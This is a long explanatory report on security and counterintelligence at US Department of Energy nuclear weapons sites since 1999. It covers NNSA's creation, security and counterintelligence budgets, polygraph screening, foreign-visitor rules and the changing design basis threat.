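Richardson objected that the law would weaken the Energy Secretary just as he was bringing the laboratories under control. In May 1999 he had announced an Office of Security and Emergency Operations, with a "security czar" in charge of policy across the department. Rudman's panel approved of his energy but doubted that the arrangement would last, and it expected the next secretary to care less than he did. Without control of the money, the czar could do little more than give advice, and he needed the consent of a council made up mostly of the managers he was supposed to regulate. Richardson's argument still had some force, because a law that protects an agency from meddling officials can also keep a secretary's staff from intervening when they are right.

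When Clinton signed the act, he ordered Richardson to carry out the administrator's duties himself and to have DOE officials fill the corresponding NNSA posts. Members of Congress who had written the law protested that this cancelled the separation they had just enacted. In the next year's defence act, they barred people from holding paid posts in both the NNSA and the rest of DOE.

The reorganisation took effect in spring 2000 (GAO, *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks*). Robert Civiak, who analysed the budget for a Livermore group critical of nuclear weapons, judged that DOE's FY2001 request complied only partly with the new law (Civiak 2000). The Senate confirmed General John Gordon as NNSA's first administrator on 14 June 2000 (NNSA, *FY 2002 Congressional Budget*). That month DOE disclosed that two hard drives holding nuclear secrets had gone missing at Los Alamos.

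### What happened to the money

Before FY2001, the laboratories paid for security out of overhead, the charge that a site adds to every project to cover shared costs such as heating and accounting. If a laboratory wanted more guards, it had to raise the charge, which left every research programme with less to spend. Managers therefore had a reason to keep security spending low, and officials in Washington had no single security budget to monitor. Rudman's panel listed this arrangement among the Energy Department's recurring weaknesses because it had let managers divert security money to other priorities.

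Spending had risen and fallen with the perceived threat. DOE's security budget roughly doubled in the mid-1980s, after a 1983 report on the sites' vulnerability to terrorists. It shrank by about a third in the decade before 1999, and cuts in the early and mid-1990s reduced the number of guards by 40 to 50%. By 1999 DOE was allocating, at least on paper, more than $800m a year to the security of its weapons-related work.

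The panel nevertheless doubted that money was the main problem. In 1996, inspectors had found that Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for every armed officer. In June 1999, after months of scandal, an employee could still copy secret design data to a tape and walk out with it. The department had spent heavily on guarding against armed intruders and much less on monitoring people with authorized access. In FY1997, it budgeted $3.7m for counterintelligence and spent only $2.3m.

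Richardson's first large request, in May 1999, was for an extra $50m over two years for computer security. A year later he also asked for control of the security budget. The White House (2000) sent Congress a budget amendment that would have given DOE a separate security budget for FY2001, run by his Office of Security and Emergency Operations, although the money would still have come from several appropriations accounts. Cuts in other DOE programmes fully offset the amendment's $89.1m. The administration said those programmes would lose nothing in practice because they would no longer pay for security through overhead.

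Congress agreed to fund security separately but refused to centralise control of the money. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 4733, Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001* (2000) provides the requested $377.6m for security at the weapons sites and takes back $310.8m from the programmes that had been paying for it through overhead. The money was in the Weapons Activities account, as the administration had proposed, but NNSA managed it instead of Richardson's office. For the civilian laboratories, Congress's reason was that responsibility for security had to stay with the managers who ran the operations, according to the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security*, part of its FY2002 budget request.

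Most of the $66.8m that Congress did not take back was probably not new money. About $20.8m was for construction projects already under way at Los Alamos and Pantex. The remaining $46.0m equals the amount the White House had proposed to add to Weapons Activities for security. It had also proposed to cut $44.7m from NNSA's other programmes, which had been paying overhead too.

The change to direct funding is well documented. The Department of Energy's *Secure Transportation Asset*, a chapter of the FY2002 request that also covers security at the weapons sites, confirms that they moved from overhead to direct funding in FY2001. The department recalculated the FY2000 and FY2001 figures on a common basis, in millions of dollars:

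| Weapons site security | FY2000 | FY2001 | FY2002 request | Change, FY2000 to FY2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | 329.8 | 330.5 | 364.3 | +0.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 36.5 | 28.8 | 58.0 | −21.0% |
| Personnel security | 12.7 | 14.6 | 17.0 | +14.4% |
| Construction | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.6 | +40.5% |
| Total | 393.8 | 394.7 | 448.9 | +0.2% |

In the first full budget year after the scandal, security spending at the weapons sites was flat, so it fell after inflation. Cybersecurity spending dropped by a fifth, although the best-proven failure in the affair was an employee copying files from one computer system to another. Any of Richardson's extra computer money that reached the sites did not last into FY2001. Congress gave Weapons Activities $376m more than the administration's amended request, though part of that was transfers from other accounts. The rise in security funding came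 in the FY2002 request, which included twice as much for cybersecurity and 13.7% more overall.

The figures cover less than the $800m that the panel cited, probably because they leave out the convoys, counterintelligence, headquarters and sites that DOE ran for other purposes. The convoys received 10% more in FY2001, but for reasons unrelated to spying. DOE was recruiting more couriers, replacing old trailers and paying for earlier retirement.

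Nextgov's *DOE on hunt for funding* (2000) instead reports that DOE was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars for FY2001 to "dramatically increase" security. John Gilligan, the department's chief information officer, said the exact amount was classified. The unclassified budget shows no increase on that scale, and the figure may describe the new separate security budget, which was mostly money DOE was already spending.

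Direct funding made security budgets less flexible. A laboratory director could previously move overhead money to security within days if work on the site changed. Under the FY2001 rules, managers could shift no more than $5m or 5% of a programme's budget, whichever was less, without first asking the appropriations committees. The Department of Energy (DOE) reported that it now had to plan further ahead to compensate, and it asked for more programme management money to do so. Outside customers were another difficulty because they had been paying for security through the same overhead charge. Congress expected to recover about $40m from them across the department in FY2001 and told DOE to include such sums in its security budget from then on.

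## What did counterintelligence cost after 1998, in money and to science?

Counterintelligence, unlike other parts of security, got new money quickly. DOE requested $45.2m for it in FY2001, about twelve times the FY1997 budget. That was only about a ninth of what the weapons sites received that year for guards, computer security and clearances, and it had to cover DOE's civilian laboratories as well. The programme also harmed the scientists it questioned, tested and vetted, but that harm is harder to quantify.

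### Presidential Decision Directive 61

DOE had run a counterintelligence programme since 1988 but gave it little support. In the 1980s the work belonged to the office that guarded buildings, and in the 1990s to one that mainly assessed foreign weapons programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* (2009). An FBI agent lent to DOE in 1988 could not get access to senior managers. In 1994 the FBI withdrew two more agents, who had complained of the same thing, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported. Between 1988 and the mid-1990s, the number of foreign visitors to the main weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900 a year. Visitors from countries that DOE calls "sensitive", because it sees their intelligence services as hostile, rose from 500 to more than 1,600. The counterintelligence budget fell almost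 continuously over the same period.

In July 1997 DOE officials briefed President Clinton's national security adviser on suspected Chinese espionage. The adviser ordered a review by an interagency board, which made 25 recommendations, and in October the heads of the CIA and FBI pressed Energy Secretary Federico Peña to act. The officials involved wanted a presidential order because they expected DOE's staff to ignore the secretary but hoped that "if the President spoke, the bureaucracy might at least listen". Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61 on 11 February 1998.

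The full directive is classified, but an unclassified summary covers its main provisions. Clinton split counterintelligence and foreign intelligence into separate offices, each reporting directly to the Energy Secretary. A senior FBI executive would run the counterintelligence office, with direct access to the secretary and to the directors of the CIA and FBI. Counterintelligence officers at each laboratory would report to that executive and have direct access to the laboratory's director. DOE had to write counterintelligence goals into the laboratories' contracts, with measures of whether the contractors met them.

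Edward Curran of the FBI took over the new office on 1 April 1998 and finished a study with 46 recommendations on 1 July, the day after Peña resigned. Peña's successor, Bill Richardson, endorsed it in November, and the laboratories received the final plan on 4 March 1999, two days before the *New York Times* story about Los Alamos. In the meantime, DOE officials had argued over whether the programme should cover the civilian laboratories and how widely to use lie detectors. The office's reporting line was also uncertain for a while. In October 1998 the Department of Energy (1998) told Congress that the office reported to the deputy secretary, one step lower than Clinton had ordered.

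### The budget, while it was public

Most of the yearly figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the FY2000 and FY2001 editions of the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Executive Budget Summary*.

| Fiscal year | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3.7 | Budget, of which DOE spent 2.3 |
| 1998 | 7.6 | Appropriation |
| 1999 | 22.5 | Appropriation of 15.6, plus 6.9 moved in during the year |
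| 2000 | 37.4 | Appropriation of 39.2, less later cuts |
| 2001 | 45.2 | Request |

In March 1999 the Department of Energy announced that it had doubled its counterintelligence budget twice in two years, to $31.2m in FY2000. The FY2000 figure was only a request, and $12.6m of it was to come from other defence programmes at the laboratories, with Curran's office directing how they spent it. Congress appropriated $39.2m, which the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Beefs Up Anti-Spy Budget for Nuclear Labs* attributed to anger over the allegations of Chinese spying. The scandal therefore accounts for perhaps $8m of the FY2000 money, the difference between DOE's planned spending and the appropriation. Most of the growth had been under way since the 1998 directive.

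Staff numbers are harder to find than budget figures. DOE said the FY2001 request would fully staff the programme but did not say how many people that meant. By 2009 DOE had 19 counterintelligence field offices, seven led by senior federal officers and the rest by experienced contractor employees. The FBI also had 16 agents at 12 DOE locations.

The yearly figures seem to have dropped out of public view by February 2004. The budget volume that the Department of Energy (DOE) sent Congress that month has no counterintelligence chapter in its table of contents, though the money could have appeared elsewhere. In 2006 Congress told DOE to state its counterintelligence budget request separately each year, with NNSA's share broken out, but in an "appropriately classified" form. Committee members may have had better figures since then, but none have been public.

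### Two offices, then one

When Congress created NNSA in 1999, it gave the new agency its own counterintelligence office and kept Curran's office at DOE. The DOE office wrote policy for all sites but could carry it out only at those outside NNSA. NNSA's office carried it out at the weapons laboratories and plants. The two offices shared some analysts and investigators.

The argument for this arrangement was that DOE had neglected counterintelligence for two decades, and an office devoted to the weapons laboratories would give them its full attention. The argument against it was that spying could cross the boundary between NNSA and civilian sites. Foreign scientists often visited both, so information about one visitor could be split between two offices with separate chiefs.

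In January 2003 the National Counterintelligence Executive, a federal office that monitors counterintelligence across the government, reviewed DOE's and NNSA's separate counterintelligence offices for the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Counterintelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* summarizes the findings. Both offices were making progress on planning and procedures, but they sent field sites duplicate and sometimes contradictory instructions, misrouted sensitive information about investigations, and contacted the FBI without telling each other. The reviewers thought these problems were manageable for the time being and worried mainly that a serious case could go wrong later. DOE officials suspected NNSA officials of making their own policy, and NNSA officials replied that they had to because DOE's policy was inadequate.

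The heads of the CIA and FBI endorsed the review, and Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham asked Congress for a single counterintelligence office under his control. In March 2004 the Department of Energy (2004) said that having two offices impeded coherent counterintelligence and that NNSA's own administrator agreed. The Senate Armed Services Committee was willing to merge the offices, but under NNSA. The House objected, and Congress kept both.

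Congress gave way in 2006 and moved NNSA's counterintelligence office into DOE's, with a clause to undo the merger in 2010. DOE had meanwhile combined its intelligence and counterintelligence offices, so the work Clinton had separated in 1998 was back inside a larger organisation. House and Senate negotiators complained that this left counterintelligence activities "organized as they were when the Department experienced significant counterintelligence problems".

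Supporters of the merger said it let analysts work out which secrets foreign services wanted and protect those first. Critics told the Congressional Research Service that foreign intelligence was absorbing the money. They said counterintelligence offices at the six largest laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories, had been cut by 10% while the headquarters budget grew. DOE officials replied that all six had received increases. Because the budgets were classified, outsiders could not tell who was right. More convincingly, the critics also complained that the counterintelligence chief no longer controlled his budget or staff and could now see the secretary only with his superior's agreement. Even so, the Senate voted in 2009 to make the merger permanent, and DOE still has a single Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence.

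Bringing in FBI people also carried risks. In April 2003 Livermore's security director, a former FBI agent, resigned amid allegations of an affair with Katrina Leung, an FBI informant whom the bureau had come to suspect of also working for China. Prosecutors never charged him, and Leung received probation after pleading guilty to lying and a tax offence. FBI officials reportedly feared that she had compromised every Chinese espionage case the bureau had handled since 1991.

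### Lie detectors

The polygraph was the most disputed of the new tools. It records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Curran's office used it, along with financial disclosure and a review of foreign travel and contacts, to vet people in the most sensitive jobs. Officials hoped it would expose a spy whose record was clean.

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the evidence for DOE in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence for screening could support. An examiner can set the pass mark to catch most spies or to spare most loyal employees:

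| Pass mark | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, investigators have 1,606 people to look into, and only one in 200 of them is a spy. With the second they have 41, but eight of the ten spies have passed a security test and may attract less suspicion as a result. Because 9,990 of the 10,000 people are loyal, even a modest error rate among them makes the loyal people who fail far outnumber the spies who do. Most of the research also concerned specific events, such as a theft, where the examiner knows what to ask about, but screening involves no such event.

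The council concluded that the test was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees. Supporters of the polygraph argue instead that it frightens off some would-be spies and prompts others to confess. The council accepted that this could happen, though it could happen with any device people believed in. DOE at first proposed to keep its programme as it was, then in 2006 gave up routine screening and kept the polygraph for narrower purposes, such as resolving a specific concern about someone.

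### Foreign visitors

Checks on foreign visitors had become looser in the decade before the scandal. In 1988 DOE required a records check on every visitor from a communist country. By 1996 it required one only for people from sensitive countries who would enter a secure area or discuss a sensitive subject. A DOE task force found the department's definition of "sensitive subject" too vague to use. From 1994, Los Alamos and Sandia were allowed to skip some background checks, partly to save money. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, suspected intelligence agents visited laboratories without officials knowing their backgrounds beforehand. About 7,600 foreign scientists visited the weapons laboratories in 1998, a third of them from sensitive countries.

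Excluding foreign scientists would also have hurt the laboratories' research. The board pointed to a prize-winning supercomputing team at Oak Ridge made up of three Chinese citizens and a Hungarian, and to foreign specialists working on fluid dynamics at Livermore. It complained that DOE did not know who was visiting or what they discussed, a problem that better records could fix without turning many people away.

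### Watching the people already inside

Foreign visitors mattered less than employees in the best-documented breach of the period, Wen Ho Lee's copying of weapons codes. The board also found gaps in how employees were handled. Someone under FBI investigation for spying could sometimes get a new or renewed clearance, and in practice DOE held renewals to a lower standard than first-time applications. The FBI often preferred to leave a suspect in place while it gathered evidence, but protecting the secrets meant removing the person at once, and the government had no regular way to choose between the two.

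Federal rules issued after the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010 require agencies to monitor activity on classified networks and to combine the warning signs held by security, personnel and counterintelligence staff. DOE set up its insider threat programme in 2014. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (called the General Accounting Office until 2004) found that DOE had still not put all the required measures in place. One familiar reason was that DOE had divided the programme between its security and counterintelligence offices. DOE had also not worked out what resources the programme needed, so it had little basis for judging whether it was spending enough.

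### The Hamre commission and the cost to science

In October 2000, a few months after two hard drives of nuclear secrets went missing at Los Alamos, Richardson asked John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to study the effect of all this on the laboratories. Hamre's commission had 19 members from science, defence, intelligence, law enforcement and universities, and in 2002 it reported on the civilian laboratories as well as the three weapons laboratories.

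Its central finding was that scientists and security staff had lost trust in each other. Security staff thought scientists did not understand the threat and needed detailed rules, while scientists thought security staff cared more about showing compliance than about protecting secrets. Hamre writes in *Science and Security at Risk*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that morale fell as a result, most of all at the weapons laboratories, where the new measures were harshest and seemed arbitrary. DOE had also applied many of them to laboratories that did little or no secret work.

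Counterintelligence officers depend on scientists to tell them about an odd question at a conference or a colleague's unexplained trip. Some NNSA officials said this was also true of their own methods, which relied on friendly briefings and debriefings. One critic of DOE's approach after the merger compared it to a dragnet that presumed guilt.

How much science the laboratories lost is less certain. The commission relied largely on field visits and discussions, which are better evidence of how people felt than of how many left or turned down jobs. Foreign students rose from 16% to 19% of total staff at the civilian laboratories between 1996 and 2000, according to Hamre's own figures, so the new rules had not yet driven them away. Hamre described the loss of talent mainly as a future danger.

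In *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security*, the commission's director, Anne Witkowsky, wrote that DOE had greatly increased funding for security and counterintelligence but had spent almost none of it on systems to replace slow, paper-based procedures. Better databases could have revealed patterns across visits, networks and sites, and saved scientists some of the paperwork. The commission wanted DOE to protect its few highly sensitive activities well and leave most other research alone. It also wanted the managers responsible for the work to control the security budget, and each laboratory director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer. Rudman's panel had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the 1990s, when managers who controlled the money let security shrink. To prevent this, the commission proposed holding the directors strictly accountable, which DOE had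 rarely managed to do.

The harm to Asian American employees does not appear in the budget tables. A task force on racial profiling, which Richardson set up in 1999, reported in January 2000 that the spy scandal had created an atmosphere of distrust and suspicion towards them. Asian American academic groups then urged scientists to boycott jobs at the laboratories. Because China was the main suspect in the W88 inquiry, investigators could reasonably look for people with contacts there. But treating ancestry as a sign of such contacts risked putting off recruits and the employees best able to notice an approach from China.

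Recent limits on access are based on citizenship. In the FY2025 defence authorisation act, Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories and plants, starting in April 2025, unless officials grant a waiver. The ban is easier to enforce than the rules of the 1990s because nobody has to decide whether a conversation is sensitive. But it also excludes harmless visitors, and a foreign intelligence service can still recruit an American or a citizen of a friendly country. In January 2025, DOE also added South Korea, a US ally, to the lowest tier of its sensitive-country list, so South Korean scientists need extra review before they can visit.

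## How does the assumed threat set the security bill?

DOE spent tens of millions of dollars a year on counterintelligence when that budget was public. Guarding its sites against armed attack costs hundreds of millions a year, and much of that depends on how many attackers DOE tells each site to expect. DOE sets this number, which is not public, in a document called the design basis threat. It has revised the document at least six times since 1999, and at least twice it told most sites to prepare for a weaker attack than before.

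### From an intelligence estimate to a budget request

The process starts with a classified estimate called the Postulated Threat, which the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency writes with the security offices of several other agencies, including DOE. According to Nazzaro's summary, the January 2003 edition described the attackers as probably a small to medium-sized group, well armed and trained, though a larger force was possible if the group needed one for an important goal. It also listed aircraft and several vehicle bombs among the weapons terrorists might use.

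DOE then uses the estimate to define an official attacker. The design basis threat gives the size and aims of the attacking group, and a companion document, the Adversary Capabilities List, covers its weapons, equipment and tactics. DOE can depart from the estimate. In 1999 it adopted the number of terrorists in the 1998 edition of the estimate, but in 2003, for most sites, it chose a number below the estimate.

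Each site next runs its vulnerability assessment against this official attacker, and the method affects how many guards the site appears to need. DOE replaced its old risk equation partly because it did not fully count a site's multiple layers of defence. The new method, which GAO says was fully in use by 2006, estimates the chance of detecting and stopping attackers at each layer. The real values are classified, but as an invented example, suppose the outer fence and the inner building would each independently stop half of all attacks. Together they would stop three-quarters, so a method that ignored one of them would overstate how many guards the site needed.

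The site also needs a protection strategy. The most expensive is denial of access, which keeps attackers from reaching the material. When DOE told all its sites to plan for denial of access in October 2001, some that were not already planning for it estimated the cost at $30m to $200m each.

The strategy determines how many officers must be on duty at all times to defeat the assumed attackers without outside help. Sensors and barriers can replace some of them by giving the rest more time to respond. The contractor estimates the cost of the officers and equipment, and NNSA uses that estimate in preparing its budget request.

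### What one guard post costs

Staffing a post all year takes 8,760 hours. If an officer can stand guard for about 1,800 hours a year, after leave, sickness and training, the arithmetic for FY2026 is as follows:

- 8,760 hours ÷ 1,800 hours = about 4.9 officers per post
- $666.0m for protective forces ÷ 2,200 officers = about $303,000 per officer
- 4.9 officers × $303,000 = about $1.5m per post per year

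The $303,000 covers training and equipment as well as pay. The 1,800 hours is an assumption, and at 1,600 hours the same post would cost nearly $1.7m. The result is also an average, and a site that adds one post to a large force would probably pay less because it already has a firing range and a command centre.

Ten more posts would cost about $15m a year at this rate, almost a tenth of what Los Alamos received for security in FY2026. The number of posts needed for each extra attacker depends on a site's terrain and buildings, and DOE keeps its analyses of this classified.

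### The standards since 1999

| Issued | Official attacker | Deadline for sites | Public cost figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The same small group for every Category I site | In force in 2001 | None |
| May 2003 | Larger, and largest where a site holds complete weapons | End of FY2006 | $134m requested for FY2005 |
| October 2004 | Larger again | October 2008 | $384m to $584m extra at five sites outside NNSA |
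| November 2005 | About a quarter fewer attackers at most sites, according to a watchdog group | End of 2008 at most sites | No total |
| August 2008 | Generally smaller and less capable than in 2005 | Not public | Not public |
| November 2016 | Numbers and capabilities adjusted, direction not public | Not public | Not public |

DOE officials realised immediately after 11 September 2001 that the 1999 standard was obsolete. It mentioned air attacks but set out no measures against them. The department's security office had also decided in 1998 that terrorists would have little interest in scattering radioactive material from a site that met baseline requirements. DOE still took 21 months to replace the standard.

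In the meantime, DOE raised the alert level. Within hours of the attacks, sites brought in nearly 30 extra measures, such as more vehicle searches, wider clear zones against truck bombs, and more guards with heavier weapons. Sites estimated the unplanned cost at $18,000 to nearly $200,000 a week each, mostly in overtime, or about $10m a year at the top of the range. DOE's Inspector General found that the overtime had tired the guards, made it harder to keep them and cut into their training. One site had to postpone buying weapons that could stop armoured vehicles because of the cost of the alert. Most sites never used their computer models or full-scale exercises to check whether the extra measures would work, so DOE could not say how much protection they provided.

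An NNSA task force also listed more than 80 improvements that the agency could finish in five or six years, costing over $2bn in total, or at least $330m to $400m a year. The weapons sites' entire security budget in FY2001 was $394.7m, so carrying out the full list would have nearly doubled it.

Nazzaro gave several reasons for the 21 months. The Postulated Threat came out nine months late because the intelligence agencies were busy after the attacks and disagreed about the size of the threat and the money needed to meet it. DOE officials then disagreed among themselves about the same questions. Their normal procedure also allowed 60 days for comments on a proposed policy and another 60 to settle disputes, and they went through four drafts. The security office's policy director replied that his staff had worked as fast as the late estimate and the procedure allowed. Nazzaro accepted only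 part of this, since DOE had been working on its own document for most of that time. Meanwhile, NNSA had largely stopped writing site security plans while it waited for the new standard.

### May 2003: a bigger attacker and no price

In its 2003 standard, DOE based the size of the assumed attack on what a site held. For sites with complete weapons or test devices, it set the number of attackers near the low end of the intelligence estimate. For other Category I sites, including some that made weapon components, it set a smaller number, about the same as in the early 1980s. Both numbers were higher than in 1999. DOE also added sabotage with radioactive, chemical or biological material to the list of threats. It left stopping hostile aircraft to other agencies, though sites had to consider storing material in ways that would limit the damage.

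DOE's inspectors objected to the smaller number of attackers because intruders at some of these sites might be able to assemble a crude nuclear device on the spot and cause a nuclear explosion, as they could with a stolen weapon. Nazzaro agreed. In April 2004, after a special team had studied the danger, DOE ordered immediate improvements at its Category I sites.

Sites had until the end of FY2006 to comply with the new standard. Many assumed that inspectors would hold them to the 1999 standard until then. One NNSA site planned to start new work with special nuclear material under security plans that did not meet even the 1999 standard, and NNSA postponed the work after inspectors complained. Most sites thought they would need two to five years to comply, if they received the funding.

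DOE had no official estimate of the total cost of meeting the new standard, and would not give Nazzaro its preliminary figures because they were not official. The FY2003 and FY2004 budgets included nothing for the new standard, and DOE spent most of the extra security money it received in those years on the higher alert level. For FY2005 it requested $90m for NNSA, $18m for the convoys and $26m for its cleanup sites. DOE officials considered the data behind these requests poor, since most sites had not finished the vulnerability assessments that would show what they needed. The estimates also left out major costs that would be paid from other budgets, such as closing buildings and moving plutonium between sites.

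Nazzaro warned that some sites would be at higher risk under the new standard than under the old one. This was partly because DOE was now comparing their guards and fences, which had not become weaker, with a stronger attacker. The warning meant that the earlier ratings had made some sites look safer than they were.

DOE did not comment on Nazzaro's seven recommendations individually. It wrote that it was committed to an accurate standard and would consider each recommendation as part of its management priorities for 2004. Over the following years it acted on most of them. NNSA's *Design Basis Threat*, a page about its response, reports that the agency met the goals of this first standard at its most heavily protected sites. But DOE had replaced that standard twice by the FY2006 deadline.

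### October 2004 and the retreat a year later

In October 2004 DOE issued a tougher standard, prompted by Nazzaro's report, criticism in Congress and a new review of intelligence. The deputy secretary issued it as a directive, bypassing the comment procedure that had slowed the previous one. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has long campaigned on security at the weapons sites, described the new standard in *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009). It said guards had to be ready to repel nearly as many attackers as the 19 hijackers of September 2001, armed with deadlier weapons and much larger truck bombs than DOE had assumed in 2003. DOE keeps the real numbers secret, so outsiders cannot check this.

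Sites had until October 2008 to meet the new standard. The best public evidence of the cost is a July 2005 GAO report on five sites outside NNSA, including Savannah River and Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state. Security officials there gave a preliminary estimate of $384m to $584m in extra spending over several years. DOE was requesting just over $300m a year for security at the same sites, so the new standard would have cost between one and two years of their security budgets. No comparable figure for the weapons laboratories is public.

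GAO also interviewed 105 guards at the five sites. Most thought they could do their existing job, but 74 were not at all confident that they could defeat the attacker assumed in the new official threat. GAO chose the guards at random but cautioned that the results did not represent the whole force.

DOE planned to respond with an "elite force" trained along the lines of the US Special Forces. For decades its guards had spent more time keeping order and controlling entry than preparing for battle. Changing that required tougher fitness rules, new federal regulations, revised union contracts and a way for older officers to move to other work or retire. Under DOE's draft plan, the full benefit would arrive in FY2010, after the deadline. DOE also hoped that longer-range sensors and remotely operated guns would reduce the need for extra guards, but its budget request for developing such technology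 fell from over $20m in FY2004 to $14.5m in FY2006, about 1% of its security budget. The sites were also relying heavily on moving their material to fewer places, but DOE had no department-wide plan for this.

DOE agreed with the 2005 report and accepted its five recommendations. But when GAO asked for one funded plan covering guards, technology and material, DOE replied with a list of separate efforts, which GAO doubted would be enough to meet the deadline. According to GAO's later follow-up, DOE never combined them into a single plan, but GAO eventually counted the recommendation as met because the separate plans had made gaps between budgets and requirements easier to see.

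DOE lowered its standard for the assumed threat on 29 November 2005, 13 months after raising it. POGO attributes the decision to cost. In a later article on the missed deadlines, POGO wrote that the change cut the assumed number of attackers by about 25% at most sites, including some where intruders might be able to build a crude bomb. The 2004 level still applied to Pantex and the convoys, which handle complete weapons. POGO also reports that in January 2006 the NNSA administrator judged even the reduced standard unachievable under White House budget limits.

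He was largely right about the deadline. POGO's article, drawing on an unreleased GAO briefing, reported that in 2007 fewer than half of eleven sites were on course to meet the standard by 2008. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008) reports that NNSA had exempted Livermore from the standard. Livermore then held about a ton of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and about seven million people lived within 50 miles of it.

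GAO reported in 2010 that annual funding for guards and physical security systems grew by almost 60% after inflation between FY2001 and FY2008, to $862m. That implies annual funding rose by about $320m, from about $540m in 2008 dollars. Nobody has published how much of the increase went to meeting successive standards and how much to overtime and higher alert levels.

Officers feared that new fitness requirements, part of the drive for tougher guards, would force them out before they could retire. This fear contributed to a 44-day strike by the guards at Pantex in 2007. Some sites did not expect to finish upgrading their guard forces until the end of FY2011, seven years after DOE proposed the change.

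### Graded Security Protection and the return to the old name

In August 2008, as the deadline for meeting the 2005 standard approached, DOE replaced it with the *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008), a classified order of which it published only the cover page. GAO, which dates the policy to November, considered it the same kind of document as its predecessors, but with a generally smaller and less capable attacker than the 2005 standard assumed. Most sites then stopped trying to meet the 2005 standard.

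The requirements now varied more between sites. POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008) cites unnamed sources who said that some sites' requirements would fall. George Lobsenz, a trade journalist, reported that the policy seemed designed to let DOE relax protection at some sites if it judged the terrorist threat less severe than before. How much money this saved is unknown, but the policy at least spared sites the cost of meeting a standard that many were going to miss.

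The department later revised the assumed threat, this time citing intelligence. In a notice, DOE said that a new assessment by its intelligence office and the Defense Intelligence Agency had shown a need to adjust the attackers' numbers and capabilities, but it did not specify whether the numbers would go up or down. The resulting *Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order* (2016) restored the old name that November and is also classified.

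DOE amended the order in September 2020. According to a DOE presentation, the changes included newer intelligence, a drone scenario, clearer rules on insiders, and department-wide thresholds for serious releases of radiation and chemicals. The drone scenario probably explains some of the counter-drone spending in NNSA's current budget, although the budget does not list the cost separately.

The Department of Energy (DOE) last changed who sets the threat in an order approved in August 2026. NNSA's sites still plan from the design basis threat, but every other part of DOE now develops its own description of the attackers, including their number, equipment and tactics, to suit each site. Los Alamos and Idaho National Laboratory, which is outside NNSA, could therefore prepare for different attackers even if both held Category I material.

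### One standard for government and commercial sites?

Two private companies that make fuel for the Navy's reactors also hold large amounts of weapons-grade uranium. Their plants, in Erwin, Tennessee, and Lynchburg, Virginia, are supervised by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2000 the NRC tightened its rules to give this material protection comparable to DOE's. After 2001 the two agencies wrote separate threat standards, and their requirements diverged.

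In September 2007 GAO published an unclassified summary of a secret report on the difference between the threats DOE and the NRC assumed. The NRC had helped write the Postulated Threat but did not think it applied to commercial sites. It had limited its own assumed attacker to one it thought a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat, and regarded anything stronger as the government's job. The companies' guards also lacked DOE's legal authority to use automatic weapons and had a narrower right to use deadly force. GAO wanted a common standard because it considered a successful attack equally unacceptable at either kind of site. The size of the difference is secret, but an opinion article in The Hill, *U.S. Nuclear Sites Lack Security, GAO Confirms*, claims that the companies were preparing for about half as many attackers as DOE sites with the same material.

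Both agencies rejected the idea. In a letter to Congress, NRC (2007) argued that each site's protection should match what it holds, because some forms of Category I material are much more attractive to a thief than others. It added that the 2003 Postulated Threat, a Pentagon product, did not represent the intelligence agencies as a whole and included a warning against using it as the only basis for changing security. An NRC spokeswoman said that no civilian site handled separated plutonium, according to World Nuclear News' *GAO calls for standardized security at US nuclear sites*.

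The argument about the form of the material has some merit, since DOE required more guards at sites with complete weapons. It explains why Erwin might need less protection than Pantex, but not why Erwin should need less than Y-12, which also processes highly enriched uranium. DOE's categories already account for form, so anything still in Category I is by definition dangerous.

The NRC's limit on what private guards can be expected to defeat is harder to justify. Terrorists would not send fewer people because the guards worked for a company, and DOE's guards were also contractor employees. To deal with any stronger attack, the government would have needed forces close enough to arrive in time, and DOE officials did not expect outside help to reach their own sites before an attack was over. Better weapons and clearer legal powers would have narrowed the gap even without a common standard.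 By October 2007 both plants had obtained wider authority from their states, and the NRC was writing federal rules to permit heavier weapons.

### Did the budget shape the threat?

Some DOE officials called the 2003 standard the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest attack the department could afford to defend against. Officials at all levels told Nazzaro that concern about resources had played a large part in setting it. An internal DOE analysis of earlier standards had found that political and budget pressure, and a wish to limit the number of guards, seemed to have influenced the number of attackers assumed. This evidence is stronger than POGO's claims about 2005 and 2008 because it comes from inside the department.

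DOE's security office gave other reasons for choosing a number below the intelligence estimate in 2003. It believed the estimate's higher numbers described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while DOE was planning for five years at US sites, where terrorists would find it harder to operate. It also believed that the estimate covered only sites with complete weapons, and that it was a reference guide policymakers did not have to follow. Nazzaro found the first two points hard to reconcile with the document, which no longer distinguished between attacks at home and abroad and covered special nuclear material as well as weapons. The office was right that the estimate was not binding, although DOE had followed it exactly in 1999.

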